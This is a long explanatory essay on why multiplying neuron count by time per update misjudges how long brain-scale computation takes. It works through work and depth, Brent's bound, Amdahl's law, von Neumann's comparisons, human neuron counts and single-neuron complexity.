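# Why multiplying neuron count by time per step misjudges how long brain-scale computation takes

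## The calculation and what it takes for granted

A serial timing estimate is a figure for how long a brain-scale computation takes, found by multiplying the number of units in a brain by the time one unit needs for a step. Such estimates appear in arguments about whether a computer could imitate a brain, in forecasts of machine intelligence and in philosophical thought experiments. They tend to give years, sometimes millennia, for a thought that takes an actual brain only a moment. The arithmetic is usually correct, but it gives the time needed by a machine that does one thing at a time, and people mistake this for the time that a brain, or any machine doing a brain's job, must need.

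### Neurons, spikes and updates

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. *Neuronal Dynamics* (Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, 2014) divides a typical neuron into three parts: branches called dendrites collect signals from other cells, the cell body combines those signals, and a long fibre called the axon carries the output away. The output is a spike, an electrical pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds. A neuron's spikes all look alike, so only their number and timing matter.

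A synapse is the junction through which one neuron's spike affects another neuron. At the most common kind, the arriving spike releases a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage, typically by about one millivolt. The receiving cell fires when its voltage has climbed 20 to 30 millivolts above its resting level. According to Gerstner and colleagues, this requires about 20 to 50 spikes to arrive within a short time. A single neuron in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, often connects to more than 10,000 others. All of this happens in parallel throughout the brain.

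A computer simulation puts arithmetic in place of the chemistry. In one of the simplest models, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, each neuron is little more than a single number, its voltage *u*. The program cuts time into short steps of length Δt and at every step works out a new voltage from the old one:

u_new = u + (Δt / τ) × (u_rest − u + R × I)

Here u_rest is the resting voltage, τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back towards rest, and R × I is the effect of incoming current on the voltage. If the new voltage passes the threshold, the program records a spike and resets the neuron. An update is one such recalculation for one neuron.

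How long a computer takes to perform a set of updates depends on whether it runs them one after another or at the same time. A tutorial from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes serial computing as a single processor executing instructions one at a time. Parallel computing means running several processes at the same time on the same problem. The University of Virginia's *Parallel Computing Fundamentals* points out that a serial program's running time is fixed for a problem of a given size.

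### The formula and a worked example

Written out, the estimate is

T = N × s × t

where N is the number of neurons, s the number of steps for each neuron, and t the time that one step of one neuron takes. Take one second of activity in a human brain. N is 86 billion, the usual modern count. If the program cuts the second into steps of one millisecond, each neuron needs 1,000 updates, so s is 1,000. Let an update take one microsecond, a millionth of a second. Then

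86,000,000,000 × 1,000 = 8.6 × 10^13 updates

8.6 × 10^13 × 0.000001 seconds = 8.6 × 10^7 seconds

which is about 995 days, or 2.7 years.

One microsecond per neuron update is a round but reasonable figure. Obeid Lab's *Lecture 11* (2011), a post on a course blog, describes a model of 100,000 neurons by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. Simulating one second of the model's activity took about 60 seconds on a single 1 GHz processor. With steps of half a millisecond, that is 200 million updates at about 0.3 microseconds each.

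A much larger run comes even closer to the worked example. In October 2005 Izhikevich finished simulating one second of a model with 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses. According to his note, reproduced in the blog post *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, the run took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors. TCU 360's *Researcher imitates real brain activity*, a student newspaper report on a lecture he gave, has the same figures. That is 1,350 processor-days, or 3.7 years of work for one processor, which comes to about 1.2 microseconds per neuron per simulated millisecond. This time includes delivering spikes through the synapses, for which the formula has no separate term, so the close match with the example's one microsecond is partly luck. The run does show that 2.7 years is a reasonable answer for one processor of that period.

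Of the three factors, only N describes a brain. The factor t depends on the processor and the program, and s depends on the length of the time step the modeller chooses. Shortening the step from one millisecond to a tenth of a millisecond would raise s to 10,000 and T to 27 years, even though the brain under study would be the same.

A cruder version of the calculation leaves out the computer and multiplies the brain's 86 billion neurons by the duration of a spike, about a millisecond. The result is again 8.6 × 10^7 seconds, or 2.7 years. The two results agree only because 1,000 updates of a microsecond each add up to one millisecond, and they cover very different amounts of activity. In the worked example, 2.7 years of computing yields a full second of brain activity. In the cruder version, 2.7 years covers only one millisecond of activity for each neuron, and a full second would take 2,700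 years. That figure would be right only if neurons acted one at a time. A thousand cooks with a thousand stoves can boil a thousand three-minute eggs in three minutes, not fifty hours. Similarly, the brain's neurons act simultaneously, so they complete that millisecond of activity in one millisecond.

### Relatives of the calculation in print

The formula T = N × s × t is an illustration, and its exact form comes from no particular author. Several published calculations resemble it, but they multiply different quantities and use the product for different purposes.

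The closest example is a blog post, SelfAwarePatterns' *The problems with the Chinese room argument* (2019), about a thought experiment in which a man answers questions by following written rules by hand. The post estimates that a brain needs at least hundreds of billions of events to produce a reply, assumes the man carries out one instruction per second, and concludes that an answer would take him centuries if not millennia. A hundred billion seconds is about 3,200 years, so millennia is the better estimate. Multiplication is appropriate here because the man carries out the instructions one at a time. The post uses a single guess at the total number of events in place of N × s.

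Gerald Edelman, the neuroscientist and Nobel laureate, made a similar calculation in an interview for Web of Stories. He said the cortex has a million billion connections and that someone counting one per second would need 32 million years to finish. The comparison works well for his purpose, which was to convey how many connections there are, but he made no claim about how long they take to do anything.

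The habit is plainer in a reader's comment under CR4's *Simulating 1 Second of Real Brain Activity Takes 40 Minutes, 83K Processors* (2013). The commenter, "just doing some rough numbers", equated one second of full brain activity with around 6,300 years of work for one processor. The comment was about a run on Japan's K computer, and io9's *This computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity* reported that the run used 82,944 processors. Forty minutes on that many processors is 6.3 processor-years. The simulated network was roughly one per cent of a brain's, so scaling up by a hundred gives about 630 years, a tenth of the commenter's figure. An anonymous comment is weak evidence of anything except that people do reason this way and that a tenfold error is easy to miss when the answer is so large anyway.

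Engineers do much the same multiplication but leave the result as a rate. The University of Manchester's *A real-time simulation of the human brain* multiplies 10^11 neurons by about 10^4 inputs each and a firing rate of a few tens of spikes per second, which gives around 10^16 connections per second. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* examines an estimate that assigns one "typical" neuron a number of arithmetic operations per second and multiplies it by 86 billion. Both figures are throughputs, the number of operations a machine must complete each second to keep pace with a brain, rather than latencies, the time one result takes to arrive. Converting a throughput into a latency requires an assumption about how many operations the machine can do at once. If it handles one connection at a time and each takes a microsecond, Manchester's 10^16 connections take about 317 years to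 simulate one second of brain activity. With enough hardware working in parallel, they take one second.

### Three questions, one product

People use the product to answer three questions, and it answers only one of them directly.

T correctly gives the time a single processor would take, and is as accurate as the numbers used to calculate it. One processor making 8.6 × 10^13 updates, at a microsecond each, would take 2.7 years.

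The calculation takes as a premise that the brain's activity lasts one second. That is why s is 1,000, the number of milliseconds in a second, and no choice of N or t can turn that second into years. In a brain, N is the number of processors. In *Cached Thoughts*, on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, compares the brain to a computer built from processors that manage only 100 steps per second, and observes that one would need a hundred billion of them to get anything done in real time. In his comparison, the large number of neurons is why slow parts can keep up, whereas in the serial estimate it is the reason for the delay.

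T is only a starting point for estimating how fast a parallel machine could go. If P processors share the updates evenly and lose no time exchanging spikes, the run takes T / P. A thousand processors would then need about a day for the worked example, and 86 million would need one second. Real machines are slower because processors have to exchange spikes and wait for one another. Some updates also need the results of earlier ones, which limits how far the work can be divided, and the product doesn't show which updates these are.

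Researchers who run such simulations compare them by the real-time factor. *Constructive community race* (2025), on simulations of a standard cortical model, defines it as the wall-clock time that a run takes divided by the model time, the stretch of biological time that it covers:

real-time factor = T_wall / T_model

A simulation with a real-time factor above one runs slower than the brain, and one with a factor below one runs faster. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) uses the same definition. The worked example has a real-time factor of 86 million on one processor. Izhikevich's run had a factor of about 4.3 million, and the K computer, which took 40 minutes to simulate one second, had a factor of 2,400. Some smaller networks have factors below one. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*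 (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) reports a full-scale model of a local circuit of the cortex that ran faster than biological time on a single conventional compute node. Because these networks differ in size and detail, their factors do not rank the machines.

Some papers invert the fraction. *Closed loop interactions between spiking neural network and robotic simulators* (2016) divides simulated time by wall-clock time, so a high factor there means a fast simulation. Speedup is a different quantity. *Constructive community race* defines it as the wall-clock time of a serial run divided by that of a parallel run of the same problem, so a program can have a large speedup and still run far slower than a brain.

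### The assumptions inside the product

Anyone who reads 2.7 years as the time that the computation needs has accepted five things along with the multiplication.

- Only one update happens at a time. Multiplying t by N puts 86 billion neurons in a queue. Yet in the formula for *u* above, a neuron's new voltage depends on its own previous voltage and on input that has already arrived. It does not depend on what the other neurons are working out in the same step, so nothing in the model itself calls for the queue.

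- Every neuron counts, and each counts as one unit. N takes in the whole brain, whatever the task, including neurons that may contribute nothing to the thought in question. It also makes the neuron the thing to count. Manchester's figure shows how much hangs on this: counting spikes at connections instead of updates of neurons raised the serial time from 2.7 years to more than 300.

- Every neuron needs an update at every step. That is true of a program that goes through all the neurons each millisecond whether or not anything has happened to them. A program that computes only when a spike occurs or arrives would do an amount of work that depends on how active the brain is, and the formula contains no term for activity.

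- All updates cost the same. A single value of t covers a neuron whose spikes reach 10,000 others and a neuron whose spikes reach a handful. It also leaves out the time that a spike spends travelling, which differs from one connection to the next and which a machine may have to respect when it decides what to compute in which order.

- The number of time steps is the number of steps in the thought. The 1,000 in the example counts milliseconds. It would be 1,000 for a second of hard arithmetic and 1,000 for a second of dreamless sleep. How many stages of a mental act must wait for earlier stages is a separate matter, on which neuroscientists have a rule of thumb of about a hundred for quick tasks, and a modeller cannot read that number off the size of Δt.

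## Total work and the longest chain of dependent steps

In the worked example, the 86 billion updates within a time step can run at the same time, but the 1,000 time steps must run in order because each starts from the voltages and spikes of the previous one. Computer scientists describe this difference with two quantities, work and depth.

### Work and depth

We can draw a computation as a diagram with a dot for every elementary operation and an arrow from each operation to any later one that uses its result. *High-Performance Parallel Graph Coloring with Strong Guarantees on Work, Depth, and Quality* (2020) defines the work, W, as the number of dots and the depth, D, as the length of the longest path along the arrows. The University of Washington's *Parallel Algorithm Analysis* defines W as the running time on one processor and D as the running time on an unlimited number of processors.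 It also lists "span" and "critical path length" as other names for depth.

A program that adds eight numbers by keeping a running total makes seven additions, each of which needs the previous total, so its work W and depth D are both 7. A program that adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the pair sums, then adds the last two results also makes seven additions, but it finishes in three rounds, so W is still 7 and D is 3. Depth therefore depends on the method as well as the problem, and a better method can sometimes reduce it.

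Some problems allow little parallel work. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares many easy Sudoku puzzles with a single hard one that takes the same total computation. A solver can fill many blanks in the easy puzzles independently, but each blank in the hard one depends on the others, so extra processors don't help.

### How fast P processors can go

Suppose every operation takes one unit of time and P processors are available. The running time T(P) then lies between two bounds:

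max(W/P, D) ≤ T(P) ≤ W/P + D

The lower bound follows from two facts. P processors complete at most P operations per time unit, so W operations take at least W/P time units. The D operations on the longest chain must run in order, so they take at least D time units with any number of processors.

The upper bound comes from Richard Brent, whose name it carries. In a short proof, Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, starts with unlimited processors. The computation then takes D rounds, with s₁ operations in the first round, s₂ in the second and so on, adding up to W. Now give the same rounds to P processors. A round of s operations takes s/P time units, rounded up to a whole number: ten operations on four processors take three units. Rounding up adds at most 1 − 1/P to each round, and over D rounds this gives

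T(P) ≤ W/P + D × (1 − 1/P)

The usual version drops the 1/P and is very slightly looser.

The rounds don't have to be planned in advance. *More Multithreaded algorithms* (Pollett, 2015) gives a proof that a greedy scheduler, a program that assigns any ready operation to any idle processor, takes at most W/P + D time units. All the processors can be busy in at most W/P time units. In every other time unit, all the ready operations run, which shortens the longest remaining chain by one, and that can happen at most D times.

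The upper bound is never more than twice the lower one, because the sum of two numbers is at most twice the larger. That is very tight for a brain-scale estimate. Below about W/D processors, adding more shortens the run almost in proportion. Well above that number, the time "bottoms out" at D (*Nearly Work-Efficient Parallel DFS in Undirected Graphs*, 2023).

When P = 1, the lower bound and Brent's upper bound both equal W, because the term containing D vanishes from the upper bound. The serial estimate is this case. It multiplies the work, N × s, by t to get a time in seconds, with no division by P because P is 1.

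### The running example at different processor counts

The worked example has a total work (W) of 8.6 × 10^13 updates, which would take 2.7 years on one processor, and a depth (D) of 1,000 updates, which would take one millisecond. W/D is 86 billion, or one processor for each neuron.

| Processors | Work divided by processors | Ideal time for one second of activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.6 × 10^7 seconds | 2.7 years |
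| 1,000 | 86,000 seconds | about a day |
| 1 million | 86 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 86 million | 1 second | 1 second |
| 86 billion | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |
| 860 billion | 0.1 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |

With 86 billion processors, the general formula gives an upper bound of two milliseconds. Here the updates divide evenly, one per processor in each round, so the ideal time is one millisecond, a thousand times faster than the brain. Using ten times as many processors would not reduce that time, because the 1,000 time steps still run in order. Cutting the time step to a tenth of a millisecond would multiply both the work and the depth by ten, so even the best parallel time would rise to ten milliseconds.

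All of this treats an update as a single operation, but a neuron with 10,000 inputs may need 9,999 additions to total them. Adding them in pairs takes 14 rounds, and no method can add n numbers in fewer than log₂ n rounds, according to Brent's paper. Counting additions instead of updates therefore multiplies the work, and with it a serial time estimate, by about 10,000, but it multiplies the depth, and with it the time a sufficiently parallel machine would need, by only about 14.

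### Whether the time steps have to run in order

The figure of 1,000 is the depth of an ordinary simulation, which computes each millisecond from the one before. Liu and colleagues argue that accurate simulation of physical systems in general has to proceed step by step. They reason that some such systems, even idealised billiard balls, can imitate any computer, and computer scientists widely believe, but haven't proved, that some computations have no efficient parallel shortcut. The argument concerns the worst case, and Liu and colleagues accept that particular instances may have parallel solutions and that an approximate answer may be good enough in practice.

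Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, work out when one method of computing a system's time steps in parallel succeeds. The method guesses the system's state at all T time steps at once. For every step simultaneously, it compares the guessed state with the state that the guess for the preceding step would produce. It then corrects the whole sequence and repeats the process until the mismatches disappear. Each round of correction takes time proportional to log T, and the number of rounds depends on how the system responds to small disturbances.

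If disturbances die out, the whole calculation for T steps takes time of order (log T)² at worst. For 1,000 steps that is about 100, multiplied by an unspecified constant. If disturbances grow, as they do in weather, the corrections converge too slowly to be useful. Disturbances in a model brain could in principle die out or grow, depending on its connections and input.

Spikes make time steps harder to run in parallel, because a neuron's voltage resets abruptly after it fires. According to *FidLIF* (2026), most methods for running a spiking neuron's time steps in parallel change or approximate its behaviour. *Bullet Trains* (2026) keeps the exact reset. Its method checks whether a neuron will fire within a chunk of time and, if so, jumps straight to the first spike. This made training up to 44 times faster than sequential processing on several event-based datasets.

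That is a large gain, but it comes from training networks for machine learning. Gonzalez and colleagues' method would also be hard to apply at brain scale, because it uses a matrix for each time step with a row and a column for every variable. With 86 billion voltages, each matrix would have 7.4 × 10^21 entries, although most would initially be zero. A thousand ordered steps is therefore a sensible working figure for the example, but not a proven minimum.

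### What the ideal machine leaves out

Brent's paper explicitly ignores the time needed to access data, store results and communicate between processors. A brain simulation has to do all three. Each processor has to fetch voltages and connection strengths from memory, and spikes must reach neurons on other processors. If the program keeps all its processors in step, none can start the next time step until the slowest has finished the current one and sent its spikes.

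If messages and waiting add ten microseconds to each of the 1,000 steps, the whole run takes ten milliseconds longer. That is negligible with a million processors, where the running time rises from 86 seconds to 86.01. With 86 billion processors, it rises from one millisecond to eleven, so the delay accounts for nearly all of it. Distance alone becomes a problem at this scale, because light travels only 300 metres in a microsecond and a machine with 86 billion processors might fill a large building.

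*A Many-core Machine Model for Designing Algorithms with Minimum Parallelism Overheads* (2014) includes overhead in the bound. It divides a program into blocks and multiplies Brent's expression by the time the slowest block takes, including overhead. This is pessimistic because it treats every block as if it were the slowest. But it does account for processors waiting for one another. If one neuron's update takes ten microseconds and the rest take one, the whole step takes ten.

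*DePa* (2022) notes that researchers have achieved the ideal bound efficiently in practice, usually through work stealing, in which idle processors take tasks from busy ones. How close a brain simulation comes to that bound has to be measured.

### Amdahl's law

Many programs also contain parts that can use only one processor, however many are available. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, used this to argue against relying on parallel machines in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967). He estimated that 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs were data-management housekeeping, which appeared to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose system might halve that share but was unlikely to reduce it by a factor of three. Housekeeping alone would then limit a machine to five to seven times the sequential rate.

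Amdahl's paper contains no formula. The law that now bears his name is

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/P)

where f is the share of the one-processor running time that stays serial. If f is 1 per cent, 100 processors give a speed-up of about 50, a thousand give 91, and a million give 99.99. No number of processors gives more than 100.

In the running example, 1 per cent of the work takes about ten days on one processor. If that share had to run serially, the whole run would still take about ten days, even though a million processors would finish the other 99 per cent in 85 seconds. A serial share of 1 per cent would come from tasks such as loading the network or writing out results, if the program left them to a single processor. The 1,000 ordered time steps contribute far less, only one part in 86 billion of the work.

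Brent's formula and Amdahl's law can give quite different speed-ups for the same program. *Pauli Decomposition by Character Theory* (2026) analyses a program for quantum computing with a work of 2.836 seconds and a depth of 1.81 milliseconds. Brent's formula gives speed-ups of 1.997 on two processors and 3.990 on four. A separate timing test put the serial share at 5.86 per cent, for which Amdahl's law gives 1.89 and 3.40. The gap would widen on larger machines, because work divided by depth limits the speed-up to about 1,567, while the serial share limits it to about 17. The timings behind the serial share were unstable, according to the paper, so 17 is only a rough figure.

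Amdahl's law also assumes a problem of fixed size. Researchers who get a bigger machine often simulate a bigger network on it, and if the serial work grows more slowly than the network, its share of the total shrinks. The cap on speedup is therefore not a general limit on parallel computing. This matters less for simulating one human brain, where the number of neurons is fixed.

Amdahl also worried about memory. He calculated that two processors sharing a memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one but deliver about 1.8 times the performance, because they would sometimes need the same part of the memory at once.

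### What a clock rate leaves open

A processor's clock rate is the number of basic cycles it goes through per second. Comparing a chip's billion cycles per second with a neuron's 1 to 100 spikes per second doesn't show that computers think millions of times faster than brains, though people sometimes conclude that it does. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why the conclusion doesn't follow, using figures for the A100, an Nvidia chip that is now several generations old.

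The A100 chip runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second, but even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. This is partly because each fetch from the chip's caches takes between 30 and 350 cycles. A multiplication large enough to use the chip well takes about 100 microseconds. A typical language model runs some 200 of these in sequence to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, so each token takes about 20 milliseconds and a single user gets 50 tokens per second. The chip can serve many users in the same 20 milliseconds, which raises throughput but doesn't reduce latency.

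In general, the clock rate is only one term in each quantity:

latency ≥ D × cycles per operation / clock rate

throughput ≤ P × clock rate / cycles per operation

A processor that runs at a billion cycles per second and spends 1,000 cycles on each update takes one microsecond per update, as in the example. Alone, it completes a million updates per second and needs 2.7 years to simulate the second of brain activity. A million such processors, running at the same clock rate, complete 10^12 updates per second and ideally need 86 seconds. The serial estimate is wrong because it leaves out the number of processors. Comparing clock rates also goes wrong, since it ignores how many cycles each operation takes and how many operations must run in sequence.

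### Von Neumann on neurons and machine parts

John von Neumann, the mathematician who set out the basic design of the modern computer, drew most of these distinctions in the 1950s. *The Computer & the Brain* (von Neumann, 1958) compared neurons with the vacuum tubes and transistors of his day. A neuron takes roughly a hundredth of a second to respond and recover. Tubes and transistors took between a millionth and a ten-millionth of a second, so he estimated that they were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

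Size and energy use favoured the brain. He put it at about 10 billion neurons in roughly a litre, running on about ten watts. For a given volume or power supply, this gave neurons an advantage by a factor of a hundred million to a billion. Dividing that by their speed disadvantage, he found that the brain could perform about 10,000 times as many elementary actions as a machine of the same size in the same time. The numbers are long out of date, but his inference still makes sense. Slow, small parts that use little energy favour doing many things at once, while fast, bulky ones favour doing a few things in quick succession.

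The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made the same point in a foreword to a later edition, quoted in the blog post *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015). They wrote that a brain that worked like a conventional serial computer would be "a computational tortoise", but that the brain was never such a machine. The serial estimate in effect calculates how fast such a serial brain would run.

Von Neumann distrusted his own division of one factor by the other. It would be fully valid only if a machine could freely trade speed for more components, and he cautioned that parallel and serial operation are "not unrestrictedly substitutable for each other". Some operations need the results of others, so making a serial procedure parallel may be impossible or may require a different method.

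Running a parallel computation serially also usually takes more memory, because the machine has to store early results while it works on the rest. In the running example, a single processor would have to hold the voltages of 86 billion neurons between updates. At four bytes each, the voltages would take up 344 gigabytes, not counting synapses. The serial estimate includes the time this conversion adds but not the memory.

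He also used the word "depth" in much the modern sense. Arithmetical depth was the number of arithmetical operations a calculation performs in series. Logical depth was the number of logical steps it performs in series, which is greater because every addition or multiplication is itself a long chain of logical steps.

He was interested in depth more because of errors than because of time. An error that grows by 5 per cent at each of 425 successive operations becomes about a billion times larger. The digital computers he described therefore worked to ten or twelve decimal places, whereas nerves that signal a quantity by how often they fire can manage only two or three. He concluded that the brain must use less arithmetical and logical depth than ordinary mathematics does, and gave the example of the retina, where only three successive synapses reorganise the image considerably. *Brain Wars*,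 a post on the blog Language Log, reads this as an argument that whatever brains do can't involve very many steps.

Von Neumann's argument gives a reason to expect short chains of dependent steps in the brain, but it is indirect and provides no figure for their length. It rests on the assumption that errors build up in a brain much as they do in a long numerical calculation, and von Neumann allowed that relationships between the pulse trains on different fibres might carry further information.

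## Which neurons to count, and what counts as one unit

The serial estimate is proportional to N, so any error in the number of units changes the answer by the same proportion. The familiar figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain, but the other counts published so far would change the answer by less than a third. The answer depends far more on which neurons a task needs and whether the neuron is the right unit to count. Depending on those choices, the running example takes from six months to more than 3,000 years.

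### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

*The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016) reports that 100 billion neurons was the accepted figure for the human brain for about half a century. *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), a blog post on the debate, recounts that the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel looked for the research behind that number and found none. In stereology, the usual counting method, researchers cut tissue into thin slices, count the cells in small sample volumes and scale up. This is difficult for a whole brain because some parts hold neurons far more densely than others.

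Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent got round this by destroying the structure. They and their colleagues applied the method to the brains of four men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71 in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* (Azevedo, Carvalho et al., 2009). None of the men had died of a neurological cause or shown any cognitive impairment. The team separated each brain into the cerebellum (the densely folded part at the back, beneath the main hemispheres), the cerebral cortex and the rest. They ground up each part in a detergent that dissolves cell membranes but leaves the nuclei whole, then shook the liquid until the nuclei were evenly spread.

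Each cell has one nucleus, so counting nuclei counts cells. One stain marked every nucleus. A second, an antibody to a protein called NeuN, marked only the nuclei of neurons. The number of neurons in a part is then

neurons = nuclei per millilitre × millilitres of liquid × share of nuclei with the neuronal stain

Each brain took four to six weeks. The average total was 86.1 billion neurons, divided very unevenly:

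| Part of the brain | Neurons | Share of all neurons | Share of brain mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cerebellum | 69.0 billion | 80% | 10% |
| Cerebral cortex, with the white matter beneath it | 16.3 billion | 19% | 82% |
| Everything else | 0.7 billion | under 1% | 8% |

The brains also contained about 85 billion other cells, mostly glia, which support the neurons. The serial estimate excludes them. Counting them as units would nearly double N.

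The method misses some neurons because NeuN staining fails on a few types, including the Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellum's cortex. Azevedo and colleagues also left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the autopsies had cut it at different levels. They calculated that even if every cell they counted outside the cortex and cerebellum were an unstained neuron, those cells would make up only 5 per cent of the brain's cells. Although the cerebellum could hardly work without its Purkinje cells, leaving them out also makes little difference to the total.

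### How firm the 86 billion is

Four brains are a small sample. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked how well they pin down the average for men in general. Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, used the published average, spread and range to reconstruct the four totals: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. He then applied the standard formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval,

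average ± t* × (standard deviation / √n)

where n is the number of brains and t* is a multiplier that grows as samples shrink. For four brains t* is 3.18 and the standard deviation is 8.1 billion, so the margin is about 13 billion either way. The average for men could plausibly lie anywhere from 73 to 99 billion.

In 2013 Lent's group widened the uncertainty by publishing counts for five women aged 71 to 84, made with the same technique. Their totals ran from 62.1 to 72.1 billion neurons and averaged 67.3 billion, so the highest was below the lowest of the men's counts. Goriely considered the possible explanations and found none satisfactory. The men's brains were heavier, and scaling up the women's average in proportion would bring it to nearly 79 billion, but among the five women neuron count didn't rise with brain weight. He knew of no evidence that male and female brains of the same weight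 differ systematically, and neuroscientists now think the cortex loses very few neurons in normal ageing. The two sets of counts may simply contain different errors from dissection or preparation.

Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the figure, stressing how hard it is to work with human brains after death, but recommended caution in using such numbers. Christopher von Bartheld, who has written with Herculano-Houzel on the history of cell counting, also replied. According to *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature*, he agreed that it would be absurd to credit every human brain with exactly 86 billion neurons, but thought rough estimates and ranges were worth having. That isn't far from Goriely's position. Goriely objects to treating 86 billion as an established average for humans, and with data from only nine brains, he is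 right to. Those nine average about 76 billion.

The dispute hardly matters for a timing estimate, because the smallest of the nine brains would take two years in the running example and the largest would take three.

The cortical count is proportionally less certain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies whose average cortical counts were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, with individual brains ranging from 7.2 to 32 billion. The older slicing method offers some reassurance, since according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the totals that Azevedo and colleagues found outside the cerebellum fall within the normal range. Sixteen billion is a fair working figure for the cortex, but it could easily be wrong by a third or more for a particular person.

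### Which neurons an act needs

Four-fifths of the neurons in the formula are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, so it may seem reasonable to leave them out when estimating the time for a thought. In the forum post *Correcting a misconception*, a medical student leaves them out when considering consciousness. The student says the cerebellum has about 60 billion neurons, suggests that they do little more than filter signals on their way to the limbs, and points out that a person without a cerebellum can be fully conscious.

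Some people are born with little or no cerebellum. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) describes a 48-year-old man who had severe delays in movement, thinking and emotional development in childhood and adolescence, but improved over the years. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes two more people, each with only a small remnant of cerebellum and a normal-looking brain above it. Both had poor coordination and slurred speech. One, a 61-year-old man, had severe cognitive impairment, and the other, a 26-year-old woman, had mild impairment.

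Researchers disagree about how well people born without a cerebellum can function. One man, known as H.C., died in 1939 at the age of 76, and only a chance dissection revealed that he had no cerebellum. Stories about his motor skills spread by word of mouth until Mitchell Glickstein dismissed them in 1994 as medical myth-making. Boyd later challenged that dismissal in *Cerebellar agenesis revisited*, using new information about the man's health and employment.

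People born without a cerebellum have about 17 billion neurons if the rest of their brains is typical. They show that a person can talk, learn and reach old age with a fifth of the usual number of neurons, but not that the other four-fifths are idle when everyone else thinks. *Small but Mighty* (Fiez and Stoodley, 2024) reports that every well-studied person born without a cerebellum had cognitive as well as motor impairments, such as late language or low measured intelligence. In scans of people doing mental tasks, activity in the cerebellum is often as statistically significant as activity in the cortex. The surviving adults may also be a favourable sample, because many people with the condition die young. These early deaths also make the evidence on living patients sparse and inconsistent, as *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* notes.

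Fiez and Stoodley argue that the cerebellum's main contribution to thought is to make it fast, accurate and well timed. Damage to it disrupts the timing of speech and sentence processing but doesn't usually take away language. If they are right, leaving out the cerebellum is especially bad when estimating how long a task takes, because the remaining neurons might manage the same task but need longer than a healthy brain does.

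Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole cerebral hemisphere, usually to stop severe epilepsy in a child. The patient loses the use of about half the cortex, or some 8 billion neurons. Most people rely mainly on the left hemisphere for language, and a large stroke there often leaves an adult unable to speak. Yet Fiez and Stoodley note that language can survive remarkably well when a patient loses that hemisphere early in life. A young brain can reorganise after such a loss in a way that an older one mostly cannot, so language evidently doesn't require one fixed set of neurons.

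These losses can't be added together, because a child can go on thinking after losing either hemisphere, but losing both would leave no cortex. Each case identifies neurons that were enough, often after years of adaptation, but timing an act in an ordinary brain requires knowing which neurons take part in it there. Counting only the cortex therefore gives a convenient lower figure for N, but no measurement shows that a thought needs 16 billion neurons and no more.

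### Neurons, compartments and synapses

The cerebellum has so many neurons because most of them are very small, yet each adds as much to the neuron count N as a large cortical cell with thousands of inputs. A modeller who finds this too crude can count units smaller than a neuron.

One option is to count each compartment as a unit. Detailed simulations divide a neuron's dendrites into compartments, which are short sections that each have their own voltage and pass current to their neighbours. The number of compartments depends on how finely the modeller divides the cell. With 100 compartments for every neuron, the whole brain has 8.6 × 10^12 units, and the running example takes about 270 years at a microsecond per unit. With 1,000 compartments per neuron, the same brain takes 2,700 years.

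Synapses exist independently of the model, but nobody has counted all of them in a human brain, and popular articles differ by a factor of ten. *From glowing neurons to newborn memories* (2025) gives roughly 100 trillion, or 10^14, while Aberlin's magazine editorial *Special Delivery* gives a quadrillion, or 10^15. A rough calculation favours the lower figure: if 16 billion cortical neurons have 10,000 synapses each, the cortex has 1.6 × 10^14. This leaves out the cerebellum and ignores the wide variation between neurons, so 10^14 is accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

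### One cortical cell as a deep network

A single neuron can do more than the one-voltage model used earlier. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, tried to measure how much more. They fed spikes into the synapses of a detailed computer model of a large cell from the rat cortex and recorded when it fired. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict the model cell's output from the same input, to the nearest millisecond. An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, with each layer working on the results of the one before.

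Networks needed five to eight layers to match the cell well. Much of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, which passes more current when the dendrite around it is already active. Inputs that arrive close together on a branch can therefore reinforce one another. When the researchers removed these receptors from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) was enough.

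One of the successful networks had seven layers of 128 units each, or 896 in all. If a biological neuron therefore counted as about 900 artificial ones, the serial estimate would grow by the same factor, and the running example would take around 2,400 years.

This reasoning has several problems. The experiment used one type of large cortical cell, but most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum. The network's size depends partly on the kind of network and the training method. Five to eight layers were enough to imitate the cell, but a smaller design might also work.

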